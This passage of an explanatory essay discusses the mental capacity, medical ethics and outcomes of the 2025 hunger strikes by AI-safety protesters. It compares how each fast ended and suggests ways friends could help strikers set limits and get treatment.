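A person can have mental capacity and still make a terrible decision. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who suspected Reichstadter of "delusional self-harm" was looking mainly at whether his protest made sense. A doctor assessing his capacity would have asked narrower questions, such as whether he understood that fasting could kill him and whether he could seriously consider stopping. A belief that he couldn't starve would have been a much stronger reason to doubt his capacity than his fear of AI.

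The table shows how the Malta guidance applies when a striker's capacity changes.

| Striker's condition | What doctors should do |
|---|---|
| Has capacity and refuses food | Respect the refusal, even if death is likely |
| Has a treatable mental health problem | Direct them to suitable care and assess whether the problem affects their decision |
| Has lost capacity but left clear instructions refusing treatment | Generally follow the instructions, if they were informed and voluntary |
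| Has lost capacity and left no instructions | Act in the person's best interests, considering their values and any wishes they expressed earlier |
| Regains capacity after treatment and refuses again | Respect the new refusal |

Doctors can set aside earlier instructions if the striker gave them under pressure, or if the situation has changed radically since. Suppose Reichstadter had refused treatment in advance and lost consciousness, and Dario Amodei had then agreed to meet him. Reichstadter's reason for refusing would have disappeared, so a doctor could reasonably have treated him.

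Since a long fast can impair judgement, a striker should record their wishes at the start. None of the AI strikers is known to have published such a record. But Shadrach said he wouldn't fast to death, and Callender has said he will stop at certain health thresholds. If either man collapsed, his statement would be good evidence that he wanted treatment, and a bystander should call an ambulance immediately.

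Shadrach was hostile to physical interference while he was conscious. He warned that if anyone used force to stop him, including family and friends, he would make it a priority to ensure that they regretted it on their deathbed. He was entitled to refuse interference, but not to threaten revenge. The threat was no reason to withhold emergency help, which would have been consistent with his promise not to die.

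The LessWrong thread also included a broader argument about suicide and paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for their own good. One commenter argued that the law should perhaps forbid suicide because so many people choose it without being properly informed. Another objected that the same reasoning could justify stopping anyone from having children until they had studied population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with creating new people.

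A defender of the argument answered that the ability to make informed decisions comes in degrees, and that adults stop four-year-olds from doing dangerous things even when the children object. The defender thought some choices are so difficult that a ban of some kind might do more good than harm. The commenter who had proposed a moral rule against self-sacrifice also opposed enforcing it by law.

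For hunger strikes, the objection seems stronger than the answer. A hunger striker who can explain the risks and change their mind each morning is very unlike a four-year-old. Specific signs that somebody can't make the decision justify a professional assessment, not a general ban. California law allows police and authorised clinicians to hold a person for up to 72 hours if a mental disorder makes them a danger to themselves. A relative who saw Callender become confused could reasonably ask for help on those grounds, but disagreeing with his protest wouldn't be enough.

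Force may also fail to end a strike. In July 2026, Indian police forcibly moved the activist Sonam Wangchuk to hospital while he was fasting in support of a student protest movement, according to a photo caption in the Associated Press' *Indian activist Wangchuk ends 26-day hunger strike* (2026). He ended the fast only after what he called a "long negotiation". He also gave the risk of violence in the country as a reason for stopping, Sinico reported in *Indian activist Sonam Wangchuk ends hunger strike* (2026).

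Wangchuk broke his fast in front of two government ministers, his family and supporters. He thanked them and accepted a ceremonial scarf, according to Prokerala's *Sonam Wangchuk ends hunger strike after 26 days*. This is the kind of honourable ending Samin had in mind, but Wangchuk reached it through negotiation, which the AI companies haven't offered their strikers.

Waiting for the striker to decide is risky too. Maja T., a German held in Hungary, ended a hunger strike in July 2025 after 40 days, saying that "if I don't turn back now, it will soon be too late". By then Maja's heart rate had dropped below 30 beats a minute, and the authorities were reportedly considering force-feeding, according to *Maja T. stops hunger strike following 40 days* (2025). Maja stopped voluntarily but may have suffered permanent organ damage. Sympathisers who respect a striker's refusal to stop may see them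 come this close to death, which is a good reason to make every effort to persuade them much earlier.

### How did the AI strikes end?

Early in the 2025 strikes, a LessWrong commenter wrote that the most likely outcome was that all the strikers would make a real sacrifice, hold out for 10 to 20 days and then stop. The table compares this forecast with what happened. It includes Shadrach, although the commenter probably meant only the strikers outside the labs.

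| Striker | Length | Why the fast ended | Within 10 to 20 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi | 7 days | He fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop | No, shorter |
| Denys Sheremet | 16 days | He had planned to fast for one to three weeks | Yes |
| Guido Reichstadter | About 30 days | He gave no clear reason | No, longer |
| Samuel Shadrach | At least 13 days | Unknown, though he had promised at least 18 days | Unknown |

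The three strikers outside the labs fasted for an average of about 18 days, so the forecast was accurate on average, but it was right about only one of them. Its most serious error was about Reichstadter. Sympathisers who relied on the forecast would have expected him to start eating about ten days before he did, and those extra days were the most dangerous of any of the 2025 fasts.

There is little sign that sympathisers persuaded anyone to stop. Trazzi had read Samin's plea but carried on until he fainted. Sheremet stopped within a limit he had set before the criticism could have influenced him. In the closing statement Morgan quotes, Reichstadter attacked the AI companies and the "corrupt and inept governments" he accused of protecting them, but didn't say why he was ending his fast. Friends may have talked to him privately, so they may have had more influence than the public evidence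 suggests.

The way the fasts ended suggests that sympathisers could be most useful by helping a striker find a reason to stop that doesn't depend on the company. Sheremet's limit and the doctors' advice to Trazzi both provided one. Even a friend who had no hope of talking Reichstadter out of fasting could have asked him on the first day to choose a limit and a doctor.

By Pho's count, Callender will reach the 20-day mark on 12 December if he continues. His friends could still ask him to write down what treatment he would want if he collapsed. They could also agree with him on who will tell him when he has reached one of his health thresholds, while he is well enough to choose somebody he would listen to.
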